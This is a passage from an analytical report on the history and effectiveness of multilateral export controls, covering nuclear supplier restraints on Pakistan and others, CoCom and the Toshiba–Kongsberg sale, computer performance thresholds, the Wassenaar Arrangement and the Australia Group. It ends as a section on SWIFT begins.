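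In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, power-supply equipment found in lifts and many other machines. British officials inferred that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant, but they were slow to act. One of them explained that treating every order for such "grey area" goods as sensitive would badly hurt British exporters, while accepting every reasonable explanation would let some goods go to weapons programmes. In October 1978 a Department of Trade official who still doubted that export controls would work accepted a control on inverters because he saw no other practicable way to stop one particular sale.

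A British control would achieve little if Pakistan could buy inverters elsewhere. Britain therefore approached the five countries it believed made them: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. It also approached six that might: Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy. It did not approach several others that could have started making them, including the Soviet Union, India, South Korea, Israel and Brazil. Some governments adopted controls over the following years, but slowly and on different goods.

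Stewart attributes the delay to the lack of a forum, since the suppliers had stopped meeting in 1977. But Britain had its own reasons to avoid a forum, and might not have raised the matter in the group even if it had kept meeting. Britain feared that involving the Soviet Union would give Moscow a chance to build closer ties with Pakistan, and it knew that France preferred informal contacts. The United States was also running a separate campaign against Pakistan's programme, which concentrated on reprocessing.

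US priorities changed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews of recent work on non-proliferation.

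France's planned sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan offers a rough comparison. The sale depended on a single large contract with the French government, which cancelled it under American pressure. Pakistan's centrifuge programme, which succeeded, depended on many small purchases from companies in several countries.

### Iraq, and Pakistan as a supplier

Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, not supply controls, ended Iraq's secret programme, which also relied on dual-use goods. The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat that year.

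By then Pakistan was becoming a supplier itself. Khan's network sold enrichment technology abroad. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) reports that the network helped North Korea become a nuclear power and Iran come close. Pakistani officials blamed rogue individuals, but many experts doubt this because the government had shown an interest in exporting centrifuges.

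Braun and Chyba call such networks "proliferation rings". They cite revelations from Iran, Libya, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey, and argue that a growing number of developing countries could trade with one another and escape the existing controls altogether. The suppliers' failure to stop Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s thus also created a competitor outside their group that was willing to sell what they refused to.

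### Competition among sellers

Gheorghe argues that nuclear weapons spread because buyers exploit competition among suppliers. A buyer that invites four of ten suppliers to bid can choose among 210 combinations. Competition lowers the price, which leaves the buyer more money for a military programme. It also improves the product and, most importantly, loosens the conditions of sale, because a supplier that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that does not.

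The great powers want to prevent this, and Gheorghe argues that their best method is a cartel that bans the most sensitive sales, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and attaches safeguards to the rest. They can maintain a cartel only if they cooperate, which is easiest when there is a single great power and hardest when several are intense rivals. She tests the argument on three periods.

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states | Average interval |
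|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | About 4 years |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 (North Korea) | 24 years |

To measure competition, Gheorghe identified who supplied each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages and documents from twenty archives. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. She also counted the countries seeking nuclear weapons, or the ability to build them at short notice, and found twelve between 1975 and 1980 but only one, Saudi Arabia, by 2014.

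The trade figures cover whole facilities and leave out components, so they miss most of what Pakistan bought. This helps explain why Gheorghe calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group highly effective from 1975, while Stewart considers it incomplete until the 1990s. Selling a reprocessing plant takes a government's approval and years of work, and a few governments could agree not to do it, but the group had no rules for inverters. The publisher's description of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, names Iraq among the latecomers that met "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline". That may be true of the market for complete plants, but not of the dual-use trade that Iraq relied on.

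Gheorghe also studies three countries in detail. India bought in the first period and skilfully exploited the competition between suppliers. In 1955 the head of its nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to build a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans about the advantages the Soviet Union could offer. They also told Britain that other governments were interested, and obtained a better reactor design than France had proposed. American firms later built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first reprocessing plant. That technology and the Canadian reactor produced the plutonium for the 1974 test.

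South Korea began to seek a nuclear weapons option in 1969, when President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States first proposed a shared reprocessing centre, but the offer strengthened South Korea's bargaining position, so Washington put pressure on the sellers instead. France agreed to withdraw if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and gave up by 1981.

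Romania played suppliers off against one another from 1964 to 1978. It won an agreement for five Canadian power reactors and bought a French laboratory for handling used fuel, where its scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. Romania could not get the foreign help it would have needed to expand the laboratory into a full plant. It turned to a purely civilian programme after the revolution of December 1989.

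India fits the theory well. South Korea fits less well, because the threats that worked came from the United States, its protector, and from a supplier that could withhold a contract, and both could have made them without a suppliers' group. Still, the American threats would have been weaker if France had gone ahead with the sale. Romania is the least convincing of the three cases. France sold it the laboratory three years after joining the suppliers' talks, and the revolution removed Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had wanted the option of building nuclear weapons, just as nuclear technology was becoming harder to buy.

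Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, is persuaded that the balance of power affects what buyers can get, but thinks two other explanations more easily explain the overall trend. One is the growth of treaties and norms against nuclear weapons, beginning with the NPT. The other is that suppliers learned which technologies were dangerous to share. They did not understand this in the 1950s, India's test shocked them, and they may never be so careless again, whatever the balance of power.

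Some of Early's examples come too late to explain the start of the decline. The number of countries seeking weapons began to fall around 1980, but governments agreed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and the UN Security Council first required every state to control sensitive exports in 2004. The NPT is older and so a more serious rival explanation. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, suggests that the two explanations partly overlap. It finds that American dominance after the Cold War strengthened the treaty, because countries that resisted it could no longer use superpower rivalry to escape pressure.

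Gheorghe and Early differ most clearly about the future. If suppliers have learned, they should keep refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants even as the United States, China and Russia become rivals. Gheorghe expects the rivalry to end this restraint and cites Saudi Arabia, which has sought reactor bids from several countries and also wants enrichment technology. Early thinks ten to twenty years of evidence could settle the question.

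### A bargain with most, coercion for a few

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two common accounts of the NPT in a game-theoretic model. In one, the treaty is a bargain in which most countries give up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. In the other, it is a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. In the model, most countries comply willingly as long as their neighbours do, because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them.

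Some invented numbers show why the model needs both parts. Suppose that each superpower loses 6 units whenever another country becomes a nuclear power, and that coercing one country into giving up takes 8 units. A superpower acting alone would spend 8 to save 6, so it would let the country go ahead. If the two superpowers split the burden equally, each spends 4 to save 6. Each would then spend 16 to coerce four countries, which may be feasible, but 120 to coerce thirty, which is probably more than either could manage.

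Sharing also protects each superpower from exploitation, since one that coerced its own allies while the other helped its allies to arm would end up worse off. Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds because France and China became much less obedient allies once they had nuclear weapons.

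Coe and Vaynman draw on documents about how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT, and on data about the superpowers' reactions when countries failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. In the terms of their model, a supplier group is one of several means of coercion, and it can work only because most countries do not need to be coerced.

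Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who contributed to the Maddux and Macdonald forum, disputes the explanation for the change of policy. He thinks the superpowers turned against proliferation because each could now destroy the other, and because the Soviet Union was determined to keep the bomb from West Germany. He also objects that they enforced the rules selectively. Moscow refrained from criticising India's 1974 test because West Germany had by then signed the NPT and a nuclear India might help to balance China. Nuti thinks both superpowers pursued non-proliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake, and the American treatment of Pakistan after 1979 supports this view.

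Julia Macdonald, another of the forum's reviewers, finds the argument convincing but notes that it assumes two superpowers. She asks whether the United States would keep up enforcement on its own, and whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in helping. The Quincy Institute's 2026 brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is already eroding the cooperation the regime depends on.

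### Centrifuges without imports

Gheorghe, like Coe and Vaynman, assumes that a country refused help from abroad will struggle to build a bomb. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, argues that this stopped being true decades ago. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly every country could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any materials that export controls could cover.

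Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment, resources that many or most developing countries could arguably muster today. According to Kemp, access to technology was once a real constraint but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, because the technology stayed the same while states' industrial skills kept improving. MIT News reports that, according to the study, existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Kemp therefore wants governments to put less effort into restricting supply and more into addressing the reasons countries want the bomb.

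The figure of fourteen is a count of successes, so it does not measure how often countries with similar resources would fail or how long success would take. A basic centrifuge is also only one part of a weapons programme, and a government has to organise the rest.

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all obtained centrifuge technology from abroad despite the risk of exposure, which raises a further doubt about how easily they could have built their own. They may have found the work harder than Kemp's history suggests, or they may have wanted better machines or faster results. If speed was the reason, Kemp's conclusion still allows that supply controls could delay a programme, but not prevent it.

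LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* praises Kemp's research and agrees that his conclusion deserves wide debate, but doubts that one article will settle a question that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

### Supply and demand

All three accounts face the same difficulty. A country builds a bomb only if it wants one and can get what it needs, and counting the nuclear powers does not show which condition was missing elsewhere. The NPT also entered into force in 1970, India tested in 1974, the suppliers began meeting in 1975, and relations between the superpowers improved in the same years. Any of these changes could help explain a fall in proliferation after 1975.

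Gheorghe deliberately leaves demand aside. She assumes that some governments want weapons, mainly for security, and asks how they use the market. But her evidence shows that demand matters a lot. She lists Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden as countries that could build their own nuclear facilities in the early Cold War. Only Britain and France built bombs. The other three were potential suppliers themselves, so a supplier group can hardly explain their restraint.

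Brazil is harder to classify. The description of *Market of Doom* lists it with Iraq among the countries that supplier discipline defeated. But *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." This is one minister's remark, and officials have reasons to deny such ambitions, so it does not prove that Brazil lacked interest. It still suggests that a programme can fail because of weak demand even when suppliers refuse to sell.

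Alliances also make it hard to isolate the effect of supply controls. Bell (2023) credits the success of American policy partly to the country's military and economic power, which let it change what other governments stood to gain or lose by building a bomb. South Korea wanted a bomb because it feared that the United States, its protector, was leaving. The United States could therefore influence both South Korea's access to nuclear technology and its desire for a bomb, and a study of that case alone cannot separate the two effects.

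Statistical studies of many countries suggest that restricting supply matters. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) finds that countries that received sensitive help, such as an enrichment or reprocessing plant, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) finds that even ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation is linked to the spread of weapons. But countries that want a bomb are also the most likely to seek such help, so their wish for weapons may explain part of the link.

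*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* describes how a civilian nuclear programme can also hinder the spread of weapons. The programme gives a country useful skills, but it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives foreign suppliers something to withhold. South Korea, for example, depended on North American reactors, which made the threats of 1975 and 1976 so forceful. Refusing all nuclear trade with South Korea would have removed that leverage.

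The evidence is therefore strongest where a government clearly still wanted the technology when a supplier withdrew it, as with South Korea in 1976 and Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1977. Each withdrawal closed one route to a bomb, but Pakistan still had another route that it could use, unlike South Korea.

### Delay, cost and detection

Supply controls probably delayed some programmes by years. Before France cancelled its sale to South Korea, American intelligence analysts expected the country to be able to obtain a weapon within ten years, and it never did. Jacques Hymans reports in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that successful weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about seventeen. Tighter controls could explain the difference, but Hymans attributes it mainly to bad management by governments that interfered with their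 own scientists. The later group is also very small. Any delay to Pakistan's centrifuges was probably slight, because the machines were already running in the year Britain decided to control inverters.

Supply controls raised the cost of nuclear programs, though the increase is hard to measure. India had suppliers competing to offer it better terms, while Pakistan had to assemble its plant from scattered purchases. South Korea would have lost the financing for its power reactors if it had continued its weapons program. Such consequences deter governments that want foreign goodwill for other purposes. They mattered less to Pakistan, which had a nuclear-capable India next door and, after 1979, an American government that needed its help.

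Detection may have been the most dependable benefit in Pakistan's case, and it did not require blocking a purchase. Britain worked out the nature of the programme from Pakistan's interest in ordinary industrial equipment, two years before it controlled exports of that equipment. Detection can also fail, as it did in Iraq, where nobody uncovered the full programme until after the war. Denial notifications now make it easier to connect one refused purchase with another.

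*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* observes that debates at NPT review conferences judge how well the treaty is working by the number of nuclear-armed states. That number stays the same whether governments discover a secret programme in its second year or its tenth, though early discovery leaves far more time for diplomacy. But tighter controls can make discovery harder if they push a country to build its own equipment, because it then places few suspicious orders for anyone to notice. Kemp warns that a secret centrifuge programme is already enormously difficult to detect.

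## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and, for much of that time, from China. CoCom targeted far fewer countries than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exists to keep more countries from building nuclear weapons, but it covered a much wider range of goods. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers many of the same goods but names no adversary and lets each seller's government decide whether to allow a sale.

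### A veto over each other's sales

CoCom's members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, and Australia became the seventeenth member in 1989. Their delegates met in Paris and kept three lists, for nuclear items, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. They never published the lists. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, writes that the secrecy was meant to keep sensitive information from the Soviet Union and to shield member governments from opposition at home. The members also never signed a treaty establishing CoCom, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

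CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, as Bown (2023) notes, so any one member could keep an item off the lists, but could also block another member's sale of an item already on them. A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Moscow applied to its own government. If that government was willing, it sent CoCom an exception request, and the other members had eighteen days to answer, plus two weeks if they had not decided by then. Governments could decide alone only on the less sensitive goods, about half of the industrial list. No member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can block another member's exports in this way.

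The allies accepted the veto because they feared the same country and had little to lose by not trading with it. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most a tenth of their total trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

American pressure also helped. The Battle Act of 1951 denied US aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the embargoed states, at a time when Western Europe was rebuilding with American money. US re-export rules outlasted the aid. A foreign company needed permission from the US Commerce Department to resell certain American goods, and sometimes to sell its own products if they contained American parts. No other member imposed such extraterritorial controls, and some members thought they infringed their sovereignty. These members also suspected the Americans of handling allied requests slowly to give American firms an advantage.

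This pressure failed in 1982. After Poland's communist government declared martial law, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, a close ally of President Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

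CoCom itself could not punish anyone. It had about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and each member policed its own exporters. The veto therefore worked only if governments reported their sales. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then learned that France was supplying similar presses and asked CoCom for an exception. France had never asked CoCom about its own sales and did not admit to them, so CoCom turned down the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

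Members also granted one another more and more exceptions, and the number reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure began when John Walker, an American naval officer who sold secrets to Moscow, revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers needed very precisely shaped blades, and Soviet factories lacked the machines to cut them.

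In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests before but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment. The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine would supply four milling machines, each worth $4 million to $5 million, through its usual export broker. The trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, would supply the computers that guided them.

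The machines could move their cutting tools along nine axes at once. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* explains that CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more axes. The companies therefore told their governments that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Officials in both countries approved the exports on that basis, and in Japan nobody checked that the machines being shipped matched the licence. A history published by the National Academies describes the Japanese system as relying largely on firms to fill in their applications truthfully.

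Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, a disgruntled Wako Koeki employee reported it. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other clues. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that the first Japanese inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The public learned of the affair in 1987, years after the machines had been installed. By then a Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. These figures are probably too high as a measure of the sale's effect, since the Soviet Union was also making its own advances in submarine design and Japan disputed the American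 assessment.

The criminal penalties were small by comparison. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences. Prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling the machines themselves because the three-year time limit had expired. Other consequences were more severe. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and its parent company's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

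Congress wanted to go further, although the machines contained no American technology and the companies had broken Japanese and Norwegian law. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions, fearing retaliation and damage to CoCom. Large American firms also lobbied against sanctions because they bought parts from Toshiba. The 1988 trade act nonetheless imposed them for three years. The implementing order, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, barred US government agencies from buying from the two subsidiaries or their parent companies, with some exceptions.

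The scandal did improve enforcement. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and doubled its number of inspectors. Norway, which had only six licensing officials, proposed to hire more and to extend its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. CoCom's members met in January 1988 and agreed to enforce the rules more strictly while controlling fewer products, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. They lifted controls on simple personal computers such as the Apple II GS but kept them on more powerful ones.

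### Computers and the moving threshold

Computers are the closest historical precedent for AI chips. Both are mass-produced and have many civilian uses, and governments have had to decide which ones to control while the products improved every year. The limits on computers were often out of date. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as the Economist put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

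From the early 1990s the rules measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A processor's score was the number of operations it could perform each second, in millions, multiplied by 1/3 + W/96, where W was the length of the numbers in bits, so operations on shorter numbers counted for less. A processor performing 1,000 million operations a second scored 1,000 MTOPS if it worked on 64-bit numbers, but only 667 if it worked on 32-bit numbers. Extra processors sharing the same memory counted for three-quarters of their individual score, so a computer with four of the 64-bit processors scored 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

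After CoCom ended, the United States sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier had about fifty countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. The level above which computers exported to these countries needed a licence rose as follows.

| Announced or in force | Civilian buyer (MTOPS) | Military buyer (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
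| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government raised the limits five times in two and a half years, mainly because ordinary processors kept exceeding them. Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in 1999, as a supercomputer under the export rules. American manufacturers also argued that foreign competitors would take any sale they had to refuse.

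The separate limits for civilian and military buyers also relied on exporters to judge which buyers were civilian. If an exporter judged that a buyer was, it could ship a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Some American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s, and Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, later paid penalties over exports to one of them, Chelyabinsk-70. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, so that officials could object. The law (available on govinfo) also told the Commerce Department to check on such computers after delivery and report the results to Congress each year.

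This gave officials more information, but it made the threshold harder to update. At first, a change to the notification level took effect only 180 days after the President reported it to Congress, a long time when processors doubled in power roughly every eighteen months.

A bigger weakness was that the threshold applied to each computer separately. A buyer could order four computers of 1,000 MTOPS each, all below the lowest limit in the table, and link them with ordinary network equipment. The cluster would handle many scientific problems about as well as a controlled machine. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective, partly for this reason. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted only calculations on high-precision numbers. The new measure suited scientific computing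 better but still applied to individual systems.

### Conditions on supercomputers

Supercomputers were easier to control in the 1980s and early 1990s because only American and Japanese companies made the most powerful ones. The two governments agreed on a common definition of a supercomputer and on conditions for exporting one, so that neither country's manufacturers could win an order by offering the buyer looser conditions. The threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in the early 1990s, and the governments raised it to 1,500 in 1994.

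Close allies faced few conditions. Other buyers had to accept a security plan, whose terms depended on the country and the computer. The plan could require the buyer to use the computer only for approved purposes, keep logs of who ran what, and deny access, including over a network, to people from certain countries. The supplier might station staff at the site to guard the computer, and officials could inspect it and the logs. These conditions controlled the computer's use after delivery much more closely than an ordinary export licence does.

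The conditions on supercomputer exports were practical because a supercomputer was a rare, expensive machine that filled a room and needed the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running. A country that broke the terms risked losing maintenance and future purchases. But the conditions also gave buyers a reason to build their own machines. When India asked for a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting in the late 1980s, the United States refused that model and approved a weaker one with strict conditions. India founded a national supercomputing centre in 1988, and by 1991 the centre had built its first machine, the PARAM 8000, from many ordinary processors working in parallel. The arrangement between the United States and Japan kept foreign competitors from undercutting the controls, but it could not stop customers from building substitutes out of uncontrolled parts.

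### Wassenaar leaves each sale to the seller

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) calls Wassenaar the first export control regime of the post-Cold War era. The arrangement aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and related dual-use goods anywhere in the world, and its members later added the aim of keeping them from terrorists. Most members had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind, but the members did not name any states.

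| | CoCom, 1950–94 | Wassenaar, since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist states | No named country |
| Members | 17 at most, all US allies | 42 states, including Russia |
| Adding an item to the list | Unanimous | Unanimous |
| Selling a listed item | Unanimous consent, except for less sensitive goods | The seller's government decides |
| Lists | Secret | Public |

Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States wanted Russia, a major arms exporter, to join, and accepted its membership after Russia promised in 1995 to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. Russia withdrew that promise in 2000 but remained a member.

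Wassenaar members tell each other which export licences they have refused and, for some sensitive goods, which they have granted. A member that approves a sale another member recently refused should report the approval within sixty days, whereas a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has to consult the refusing government before approving. Each Wassenaar government decides which countries its sellers may export to, even for listed goods such as the machines that print the most advanced chips.

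The members thus gave up their veto over each other's sales but can still veto changes to the control list. Under CoCom, only allies could block a new control. Now Russia can as well, and it reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has also used the exchange of information between members to gather intelligence.

Ford (2022), a former American arms control official, argues in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* that controls against weapons of mass destruction are still viable because rival powers can share an interest in them. He thinks the structures for controlling conventional weapons technology no longer fit their purpose. A Russian government might well want to keep nerve gas from a small dictatorship, but it has no reason to help the United States stay ahead in quantum computing.

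### The intrusion software mistake

The unanimity rule also makes a badly written control hard to correct. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls on "intrusion software", largely at Britain's initiative, after reports that European companies had sold hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents.

The Wassenaar members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection by a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that also extracts data, changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They saw that if they controlled this software directly, the owner of an infected laptop would need a licence to take it abroad. They therefore controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it.

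This still covered much of what defenders do. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code that exploits it, to show the vendor that the flaw is real. Sending that code and an explanation to a vendor abroad could count as exporting technology for intrusion software. Security companies use similar tools to test their clients' networks, and a team responding to an attack may need to share malware samples with colleagues in several countries within hours.

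The problem became obvious when the United States published a draft of its own rule in May 2015. Security companies and researchers sent hundreds of objections, and the government withdrew the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The members narrowed the wording in 2016. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to report security flaws or respond to attacks, and excluded ordinary software updates. The United States put its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

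The first text failed because attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so a technical description covered both. The revision exempted exchanges based on their purpose. But such an exemption also depends on the exporter's honesty, because a company that sells spyware can describe its work as testing.

Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, finds that all four supplier groups struggle with fast-moving fields such as artificial intelligence and robotics, because members have to agree on precise technical limits before the technology changes. Several groups may also be discussing the same technology separately. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* adds that such fields often lack agreed technical standards on which to base limits, and that governments disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

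### The same controls without Russia's consent

When Russia blocks a proposed control, the members that support it increasingly adopt it in their own law. They still discuss the proposal at Wassenaar first, where their experts work out the wording. SIPRI reports that members adopted controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) this way.

In 2024 Canada and the United States both introduced controls on quantum computers that began at 34 working qubits, the basic units of such a machine. The match on such an unusual number shows how closely governments had coordinated. The American rule, published in September 2024, also covered some chip-making equipment and metal-printing machines. It let exporters ship many of the items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which rewarded allies for adopting the same list. In September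 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's common control list to include quantum computers, chip-making equipment and other items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt. The update took effect that November.

Wolf and Weinstein trace the change to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Until then, most American allies had limited their controls largely or entirely to items on the lists of the four supplier groups. The invasion led them to change their laws to weaken a particular country, which they had not done together since the Cold War.

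Governments that act separately avoid the Russian veto, but their controls start on different dates and may differ in wording. A government can also drop its control if the others lose interest. That risk grew in 2025, when the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. SIPRI also warns that controls adopted outside the groups weaken the groups' shared process for assessing technology. The coordinated controls on quantum computers relied on that process.

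Wassenaar has kept working on less contentious matters. In 2025 its members updated their guidance for companies, briefed non-members on changes to the lists and reviewed membership applications, according to a Wassenaar statement. South Korea took over as chair in January 2026.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group controls chemicals, biological agents and the equipment to make weapons from them. Australia proposed it after UN investigators found in 1984 that Western companies had supplied ingredients and equipment for the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War. Because Russia is not a member, the group can update its lists without Russian consent and criticise Russia openly. At their June 2026 meeting in Paris, members condemned the use of riot control agents as a weapon in Ukraine.

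The members also discussed new technology, including AI, novel ways of producing chemicals, and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. On AI, the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026) records only that they "noted both its benefits and risks", and it announces no control on AI models. The members did stress the need for effective controls on "intangible" transfers, such as emailing designs or teaching someone a technique. These controls matter more as dangerous knowledge moves without any goods. The cautious wording on AI suggests that Russia's absence removes only one obstacle, because the members still have to agree on what to control and how to describe it.

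### How well each one worked

CoCom's effect is easier to study because it had a clear target, but the estimates are rough. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control programme, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated, using documents from a Soviet defector, that the lead in microelectronics was ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s and four to six a decade later. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, and both came from officials with a stake in the controls. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development.

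The Pentagon attributed the shrinking lead to Soviet espionage. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology, and the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the Soviet Union's militarily significant Western technology. This is evidence that the export controls leaked, but also that they had some success, since Moscow would have been unlikely to employ so many people to steal technology it could buy.

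The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* goes further and credits export controls with a critical role in winning the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy, and its evidence is persuasive. In one chemical plant, Soviet managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Factories that needed this much help with legally bought equipment would have struggled to make full use of stolen designs.

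Nobody has produced comparable estimates for Wassenaar, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because its members never agreed to hold back a particular country whose technological lag could be measured. Its common list has been useful because many non-members copy it and allied governments can turn its drafts into law. But any member can still supply a listed item to any buyer it chooses. CoCom was clearly stronger by the narrower test of whether members could stop a sale, even though France and others sometimes ignored it.

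*Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a short list of militarily significant goods and the United States generally deferred to its allies. It worked less well in the 1970s and 1980s. The rules were much the same, but exceptions multiplied, the Soviet Union stole more, and the United States tried to control a wider range of technology than its allies would accept.

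## SWIFT: how a bank messaging network came to enforce sanctions

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative that runs a messaging network banks built in the 1970s for their own use. It is not a technology-control regime, and it keeps no control list and issues no export licences. It is relevant to technology controls partly because a buyer who cannot pay a foreign seller has trouble importing anything, including machine tools. Its history also shows how governments can use a neutral commercial network against their adversaries.

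### One payment from Nairobi to Stuttgart

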